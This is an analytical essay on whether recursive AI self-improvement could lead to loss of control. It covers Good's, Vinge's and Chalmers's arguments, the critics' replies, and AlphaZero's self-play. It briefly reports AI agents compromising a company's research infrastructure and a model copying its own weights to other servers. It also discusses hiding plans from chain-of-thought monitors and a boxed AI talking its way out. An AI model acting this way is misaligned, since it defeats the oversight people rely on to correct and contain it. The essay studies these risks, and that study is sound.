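# Self-improving AI and loss of control: the singularity argument assessed

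## What it means for an AI to improve itself without human input

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better system, which is then better at building the next one. Researchers and AI companies disagree about whether this can happen without human input, and whether it could happen so fast that people lose control of the result.

People have worried about self-improving AI for decades. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The term now means recursive self-improvement in which progress speeds up sharply. "Singularity" is a looser term, which in the general debate means a point past which AI progress outruns human understanding or control. AI progress could reach that point without being a singularity in the mathematical sense, where a quantity goes to infinity at a finite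 time. Companies have recently begun to pursue recursive self-improvement deliberately. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would decide for itself what to investigate and run the experiments under lighter human supervision.

### Learning, self-modification and building a successor

A spam filter in a sense improves itself as it processes more mail, but nobody thinks of it as redesigning itself, because a programmer wrote the rule it uses to adjust. Large AI models learn in much the same way on a far greater scale. They are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model gets a training example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist,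 Pachocki (2026), describes AI as roughly the product of repeating one simple optimization step many times with an enormous amount of computation. Nobody can fully describe the resulting network, but people wrote the step that produces it, and the network does not control that step.

Self-modification is a change a system makes to its own code, weights or training procedure that no rule fixed in advance dictates. For example, an AI coding tool modifies itself if it rewrites the part of its program that searches through files and runs the new version from then on.

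A system can also work on a successor instead of itself, by writing training code, producing training data or running experiments for a new model. AI companies mostly mean this when they say "self-improvement", although the term is odd because the old model gets no better and only the line of models improves.

A bit of notation helps to show when any of this becomes recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the research, write an improvement step roughly like this:

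*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, *F*ₖ)

*X*ₖ is version *k* of whatever is being improved, and *F*ₖ is the feedback on how well it does. *I*ₖ is called the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them, selects some and applies them. In ordinary learning, the improver stays the same at every step, so it doesn't need the index *k*. In recursive self-improvement, the improver gets better too.

A rising score doesn't show that self-improvement is recursive. Liu and colleagues point out that a system can keep producing better agents under a fixed update strategy, and that these gains alone don't show whether it has become better at making improvements. A direct test would give an early improver and a late one the same starting system and resources, and see which improves it more.

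The notation also shows that building successors can be recursive even if no model changes its own weights. If one model writes part of the training code for the next, it is part of the improver, and its successor can then do that job better. The size of this effect depends on how much of the improver is the model and how much is still engineers and hardware.

### How people train these systems

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text across a huge collection of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it predicts text and is not yet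 much of an assistant.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher score more likely in future. Sometimes the score comes from people's preferences between answers. For mathematics and programming, a computer can produce the score by itself, by checking whether the answer matches the known one or whether the code passes its tests.

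The evaluator is whatever scores an attempted improvement. It might be the result of a game, a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. The process selects only for what the evaluator measures, which may not be what people want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers, the only measure used in training, made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct but did not make the answers more accurate.

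An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. It consists of a model plus ordinary software around it, which stores notes, calls the tools and feeds results back to the model. Liu and colleagues call this software the harness. A person, or the agent itself, can improve the agent by editing the harness without changing the model's weights.

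### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In machine learning, supervised training uses examples that people have labeled with the right answer, such as a photograph labeled "cat". Unsupervised training uses examples without such labels. Pretraining on text counts as unsupervised because the next word in the document serves as the answer, though many researchers prefer to call it "self-supervised" for this reason. "Unsupervised" refers to the lack of labels, not to a lack of human oversight, and either kind of training can run with or without engineers watching. Pretraining also still depends on human input, since people wrote the documents.

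Pachocki uses "supervise" in both the training sense and the everyday sense in the same essay. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI tries not to supervise that reasoning in training, meaning that it neither rewards nor penalizes its contents, because a model under such pressure could learn to keep suspicious plans out of it. The purpose is to let people better supervise the model in the everyday sense, by reading its reasoning and catching misbehavior.

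### Six kinds of human input

"Without human input" is hardly ever literally true, so the useful question is which input has gone. There are at least six:

1. Examples. People write the web pages and books that a language model learns to predict.
2. Ratings. A contractor reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one.
3. The goal or score. An engineer decides that "better" means a program that runs faster and still passes its tests.
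4. The choice of what to change. A researcher decides that the next experiment will vary the training data and leave the network's size alone.
5. Approval before use. A reviewer reads a proposed code change and accepts or rejects it.
6. Resources. A company buys the chips and pays for the power; researchers call the computation this makes available "compute".

The later sections check every case against this list. An experiment in *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows why the list is needed. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and designed every experiment themselves over 800 cumulative hours. Anthropic concludes that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played. That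 seems fair for those 800 hours, and the agents clearly took over the choice of what to change. But setting the direction meant choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric, which is the whole of the third input. Anthropic also supplied about $18,000 worth of compute, and the agents ran on models that had learned from human writing.

The six inputs matter for different reasons. Removing human examples or ratings mostly affects what a system can learn and how far it can get, while removing human approval affects who is in charge. A program could learn a skill from scratch, with no human examples, and remain entirely under its owner's control. Any input that people still provide can also slow the rest. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing much more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

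### What companies mean by recursive self-improvement

Leading AI companies don't agree on a definition of recursive self-improvement. According to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published by Fortune, some count any use of AI feedback to improve models, while others count only AI that does the work fully autonomously. Under the broad definition, it is already happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

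Anthropic defines self-improving AI narrowly, as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and writes that "We are not there yet". News coverage uses the term more loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to signs, reported by Anthropic, that AI was helping to speed up AI research. The same article included a prediction about a far more demanding capability. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so completely autonomously.

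OpenAI treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes progress toward recursive self-improvement and a "full" form that the company doesn't yet know how to reach safely. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, while OpenAI says in a job advertisement that faster AI development "may culminate" in it. These statements are compatible if the term covers a wide range of degrees, but a reader who sees only one of them could be misled. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was more careful in 2025. He called researchers' use of AI tools a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, but granted that this was different from a system autonomously updating its own code (Fortune, 2025).

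Another usage has little to do with either definition. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used the term for models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them. Such a model could just keep running a fixed learning rule, as the spam filter does.

Two people can agree on every fact about what happens inside a company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. This disagreement matters because OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a rule would have to specify which inputs people must have stopped providing for the term to apply. The broad definition at the start of this section works only if writers state how much humans are involved each time they use it.

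### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems "coming to operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They focus on active scenarios, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, and distinguish them from passive ones, in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for both. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the definition further, arguing that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, even if no AI gains it.

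Bengio and colleagues name three requirements for active loss of control. The system needs the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, addresses the second requirement. Self-improvement isn't one of the requirements, though it might well supply the capabilities, as might ordinary research by people.

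AI can improve rapidly without loss of control. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People set the goal and the checks in advance. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, since it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, but the change from one model to the next is still large.

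People could also lose control of an AI that doesn't improve itself. A model whose weights never change could be released as an agent and copy itself onto rented servers faster than anyone could find and shut down the copies. Nobody could regain control, even though the model would be no more capable than on the day of its release. This hasn't happened. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers, but in February 2026 they judged this to be a long way from a system that could persist against opposition.

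A lapse in control counts as a loss of control only if control is not regained. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The failure was serious, but it was not a loss of control by this definition because OpenAI regained control.

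Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the relation between speed and control as *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), where *C*(AI) is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and *C*(control) is the capacity of people and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand, not something to calculate. Faster self-improvement raises *C*(AI). The gap can widen for a while without anyone losing control if existing safeguards have enough margin, but even a gap that isn't widening may already be too big.

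## The singularity argument and the philosophical objections to it

### Good's paragraph and its proviso

I. J. Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, and came to think that people needed cleverer machines to get them out of the trouble they were in. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was a good one, but he was wrong to expect it before the end of the twentieth century.

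In an often quoted paragraph, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, so such a machine could come up with designs for better ones. In his view this would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion and leave people far behind. He concludes that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

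Good's claim that ultraintelligent machines can design better machines follows mostly from his definition. A machine that beats every human at everything intellectual also beats every human at designing machines. If people built it, it can outdo the best its designers could manage, so it can design something better than itself. An explosion needs many such steps. The definition compares the machine only with people, so it doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. If each new machine were 1% better than the last and took ten years to build, Good's claim would be true, but there would be no explosion.

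The filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers almost always cut the last sentence short, dropping the proviso and making Good sound more cheerful than he was. In the full sentence, Good relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. But people could trust its instructions only if it were already docile, so the proviso assumes much of the control it is supposed to supply. Good argues that the machine would be able to design better machines, but he gives no argument that it would be docile.

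Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that an explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Barrat quotes biographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines from taking over.

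### Vinge's version

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity", by which he meant a point past which existing models of the world stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030.

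Vinge adds a claim about speed that Good left out. He argues that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. He supports this with an analogy. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A machine that ran such mental trials at much higher speed would be a similar advance over human thought. Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

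Vinge thought Good had avoided the worst implication of his argument. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge wrote, would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that confining the machine wouldn't work for long. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge assumed that the prisoner would want to leave, which doesn't follow from how fast it thinks. He also considered building strict rules into the machine, but he expected them to make it less able, so that competition would favor more dangerous versions.

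### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. (He quotes the paragraph without the proviso.) He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

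1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a ban. The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, though Chalmers thinks years would not be unreasonable for the later steps. His conclusion would be true even if AI++ arrived thirty years after the first AI+, a pace few people would call an explosion.

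For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could in principle emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't improve it in a way that produces more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

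The third premise produces the explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If each system AIₙ can create a successor AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough repetitions lead to AI++. To justify the repetition, Chalmers assumes the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

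He acknowledges that much depends on how intelligence is measured. If the thesis holds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore allows only measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also notes that the thesis needn't hold forever, since a hundred or so rounds might be enough.

Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that avoids the term "intelligence". It requires a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more of it, and a capacity *H* that people care about, which rises when *G* rises far enough. *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning. This version suits present-day AI better, because one can at least test how well a system programs.

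Chalmers also describes three ways the argument could fail. First, there may be no self-amplifying capacity, because intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, because people aren't clever enough to start the process, or because the gains shrink. He finds the first two reasons unlikely and takes shrinking gains more seriously. Second, programming ability might explode without much improvement in other abilities, such as skill at science or war. Chalmers regards this as an open question, though he suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting. Third, people or machines might have the capacity and not use it. He considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely thing to stop an explosion. When he discussed prevention at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government wouldn't try it, because a foreign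 power would then get there first.

Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper, and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### What happens when the gains shrink

Chalmers illustrates shrinking gains with a system that improves by 10% in one round, 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. A small change in this pattern greatly changes the result. The table starts every system at 1 and compounds each round's gain.

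| Rounds completed | 10% every round | Each gain is 90% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 2.64 | 1.21 |

With constant gains, the system passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th round and keeps growing. With halving gains, it never gets more than about 21% above the start. Even if each gain is 90% of the one before, growth stops at about 2.65 times the start. But shrinking gains don't always impose a limit. If the *n*th gain is 10% divided by *n* (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the system grows without limit, though it takes over 600 rounds to double its starting level.

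How long this takes depends on the generation time, which is the time needed for one full round. If every round takes a year, a 10% gain per round is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. A real acceleration needs larger gains or shorter rounds. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, that rounds could get shorter. Suppose AI designers double computing speed every two years of their subjective time. Once they run on the faster chips, the next doubling takes one calendar year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete, and physical limits would stop the series in any case.

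Making the rounds shorter doesn't raise a limit on intelligence, though. If each gain in intelligence is half the previous one, even infinitely many rounds in four years produce a total gain of only 21%. The machines would be slightly more intelligent and very fast, and Chalmers argues that a large increase in speed would by itself produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, puts the same considerations into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

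rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving an AI's intelligence "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance." If both stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If the AI itself supplies the effort, so that effort doubles whenever intelligence doubles, and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again. If difficulty instead falls as intelligence rises, intelligence can become infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

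Bostrom works out an example of that last case. People's steady effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months, and then the system starts contributing to its own design. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), intelligence in Bostrom's model then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow if the AI's effort begins equal to people's and grows with its intelligence, while the difficulty of improving the system keeps falling. The formula itself does little more than relate these quantities, so the outcome depends on how difficulty changes as AI improves. Researchers have since tried to estimate this with mathematical models.

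### Many small innovations

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it outpaced the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is their word for such a sudden takeoff.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood early that computer tools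 could help people build better ones, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson doubted that a glimpse of today's software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use them. Ideas also leak from one group to another. He thought this was the main reason the winners of the farming and industrial transitions gained a smaller lead over everyone else than the winners of some earlier transitions.

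Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop wasn't tight enough. He thought one factor that helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse helps a programmer work a little faster but doesn't improve the brain that designs the next mouse, whereas an AI that designs a better AI improves the designer. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

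I think a better answer would accept Hanson's account of innovation and add that AIs could supply the small insights too. A company can run many copies of a model at once, and Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers as early as 1985. A whole industry could then speed up with no firm far ahead of the others. Hanson would be right that no single project takes over, but people might still have trouble keeping up.

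### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to the idea that a system could raise its intelligence on its own. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a person's ability to solve problems depends on a body, an upbringing, other people, and a civilization's stock of books and tools as well as a brain. If only the brain improved, he argued, the other factors would soon limit what the person could do.

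This is a good objection to the idea that a lone machine could become omniscient just by thinking. It is weaker against Chalmers's second version, in which a system needs only to be good at programming or AI research in the environment where people already do that work, mostly on computers. A language model also takes in a good deal of human culture from its training text. The objection still has some force because chips, data and experiments are also part of the environment, and they may not improve as fast as the model does.

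Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science produces knowledge and instruments that make scientists more productive, yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear. Physics, for example, had advanced about as much in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950, although the number of researchers had grown exponentially. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016) gives another example, from mechanical engineering. People made tools that could make other tools more precise than anything made by hand, and this "singularity" of precision gave nobody reason to fear it.

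Nobody has an agreed unit of scientific progress, so calling it "linear" is a judgment, not a measurement. These loops also differ from the one Good described. Scientists got better instruments, but their brains stayed the same, and better lathes still couldn't design lathes. An AI that does research would be the first part of the loop that both does the thinking and gets better at it. Still, Chollet's examples show that a feedback loop can run for centuries without an explosion, so the existence of a loop isn't enough to show that one will happen.

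### Thorstad on growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow, which has to be fast and has to last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Many things grow fast for a while and then slow down. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

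Thorstad's most convincing objection is to the proportionality thesis, which remains an assumption. Chalmers supports it with one observation, that a modest gap in design ability between Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. As Thorstad says, this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy improvements had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

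Thorstad's main evidence for shrinking gains comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) studied Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports its finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry put in vastly more labor and money. Drug research shows a similar decline, from over forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted research dollars in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining problems are harder in themselves, so a machine would face the same difficulty.

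This also undermines Bostrom's example, which assumes that steady effort produced the doublings. If the effort had to grow eighteenfold, the difficulty was rising.

But the same figures can also support the singularity argument. Over those 43 years, chips went through more than twenty doublings, while the research effort needed for each one doubled only about four times. If the chips had been doing the research, the available effort might have grown much faster than the difficulty. Self-improvement slows as ideas get harder to find, but whether it stops depends on how quickly better AI adds to the research effort.

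Thorstad answers that more computation adds surprisingly little intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance. The chess result is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating means exponential growth in odds. Chalmers's worry about scales applies to critics of the explosion as well.

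The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power plants takes time, and so do experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who differed in intelligence, defined as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. A researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test was slow, and 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster, though the two search problems also differed in other ways. Researchers in the model can't invent quicker tests, so it probably understates what intelligence can do. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much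 of AI research.

A tenfold limit would still allow ten years of AI progress in one year, which is far less than the growth Thorstad argues against but could be too fast for regulators and safety researchers. He recognizes that some authors now argue for catastrophic risk without assuming a singularity, but he thinks they have more to prove, because slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react and less powerful systems would be less able to do irreparable damage. Both points are fair, but they shift the dispute from how fast AI improves to how well people respond.

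### The argument as a chain of claims

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) treats the explosion and the unfriendliness of the resulting AI as separate theses, and Luuk divides a fast catastrophe into six conditions. For the dispute traced here, five claims are enough:

1. **AI can do AI research.** Good gets this from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Real systems may do only part of the work.
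2. **Gains feed further gains.** A better AI has to be better at improving AI, and by enough to keep the process going. Chalmers assumes this in the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad shows how little evidence he gives for it.
3. **Nothing blocks the loop early.** Every loop meets a limit eventually. What matters is whether harder ideas, slow experiments or a shortage of chips stop this one before it produces systems that people can't control. A ceiling 21% above today's level and a ceiling at a hundred times today's level are both ceilings.
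4. **Oversight fails to keep up.** Vinge's prisoner illustrates how this could happen, and Good's proviso is the hope that the machine itself will prevent it.
5. **The resulting systems act against human interests.** This depends on alignment, not on the speed of improvement.

Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about 33%. At 50% each, the figure is about 3%. These figures apply only to this route to disaster. Luuk describes another, in which the dangerous knowledge and equipment already exist behind a single weak barrier, and an AI that gets past it does not need to improve itself first.

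## AlphaZero, a program that learned without human games

Board games provide a well-documented case of an AI whose improvements led to further improvements. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo had first learned from the moves of human experts. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and used no human games. That December, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess, and shogi, sometimes called Japanese chess. The journal *Science* published a paper on AlphaZero in 2018.

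### How the program learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with two parts, a neural network and a search. The network judges a position at a glance, and the search uses those judgments to look ahead. The two parts improve each other in a cycle:

1. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
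2. The search runs 1,600 short simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and produces better probabilities.
3. The program picks a move using the search's probabilities, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities move closer to the search's and its estimate moves closer to the actual result. The adjusted network then guides the search in later games.

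The search finds better moves than the network does because it checks what happens next. At each point in a simulation, it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went through that move. *U* is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates highly and turns to others if the results are poor. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%, but the first loses a group of stones a few moves later. The search will spend most of its simulations on the second move, and training will raise the network's probability for that move in similar positions. Next time, the search can start from the better move and look further ahead.

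Training minimizes a single quantity, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The result of the game is *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's estimate of *z*, so the first term is small when the estimate is accurate. The second term is lowest when the network's move probabilities, *p*, match the search's, *π*. The third penalizes large values of the network's weights, *θ*.

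The network began with random weights, so its first games were nonsense. But the rules of Go determine a winner even in a nonsensical game, so the program had correct results to learn from at the start.

### What it achieved

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, about 19 every second. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a second version, with a network about twice as deep, for 40 days and 29 million games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports AlphaZero's matches. Each match in the table lasted 100 games.

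| Match | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days) against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) against AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero against Stockfish, at chess | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, at shogi | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero against AlphaGo Zero (3 days), at Go | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on rules and adjustments made by human experts.

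DeepMind also tested whether human examples helped. It trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and came to prefer some previously unknown variations.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. AlphaZero won while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million or so. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

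### The human inputs that remained

AlphaGo Zero did without two of the six human inputs, examples and ratings. It generated its own games, and the rules determined who won, so nobody had to judge its moves.

People still supplied the goal, through the rules and a scoring method. Silver and colleagues list two other facts about Go that they built in: the board is a grid, and rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. AlphaZero didn't use the symmetries, since chess and shogi lack them.

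People also chose which parts of the program could change. Google supplied the chips, and people designed the network, wrote the loss function and decided how many simulations the search would run. They also selected the automatic procedure that tuned some of the search settings.

AlphaGo Zero used an automatic test to approve new networks. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continually. Nobody lost control as a result, because the network could only choose moves in a board game.

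### Why the improvement levelled off

In the published learning curves, AlphaZero's ratings rise steeply and then flatten. The training loss measures the difference between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the network's errors in predicting the winner. As the network improves, the search corrects it less often, so it learns less from each new game, which helps explain the flattening.

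The size of the network and the number of simulations also limit how strong the program can become through self-play. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days became much stronger than the earlier one because it had a larger network and more training. The earlier version had therefore plateaued below the strongest possible play in Go, and people got past that plateau by changing the design.

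The game also limits how much a program can improve, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so a program that keeps improving eventually has no more games it can win against a good opponent. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post on how to compare AlphaZero with known cases of perfect play, describes the program's skill as approaching perfection.

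Unlike a spam filter, AlphaGo Zero had a feedback loop in its training. A better network improved the search, and the better search produced better training data. But the learning rule stayed the same throughout training, apart from a planned schedule for the size of the weight adjustments. The program could only output moves and estimates for Go positions, so it could not rewrite the loss or enlarge its network, however well it played.

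People made the improvements of that kind. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, enough to win nearly every game against the older version, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. The developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, later made this style of learning far more efficient.

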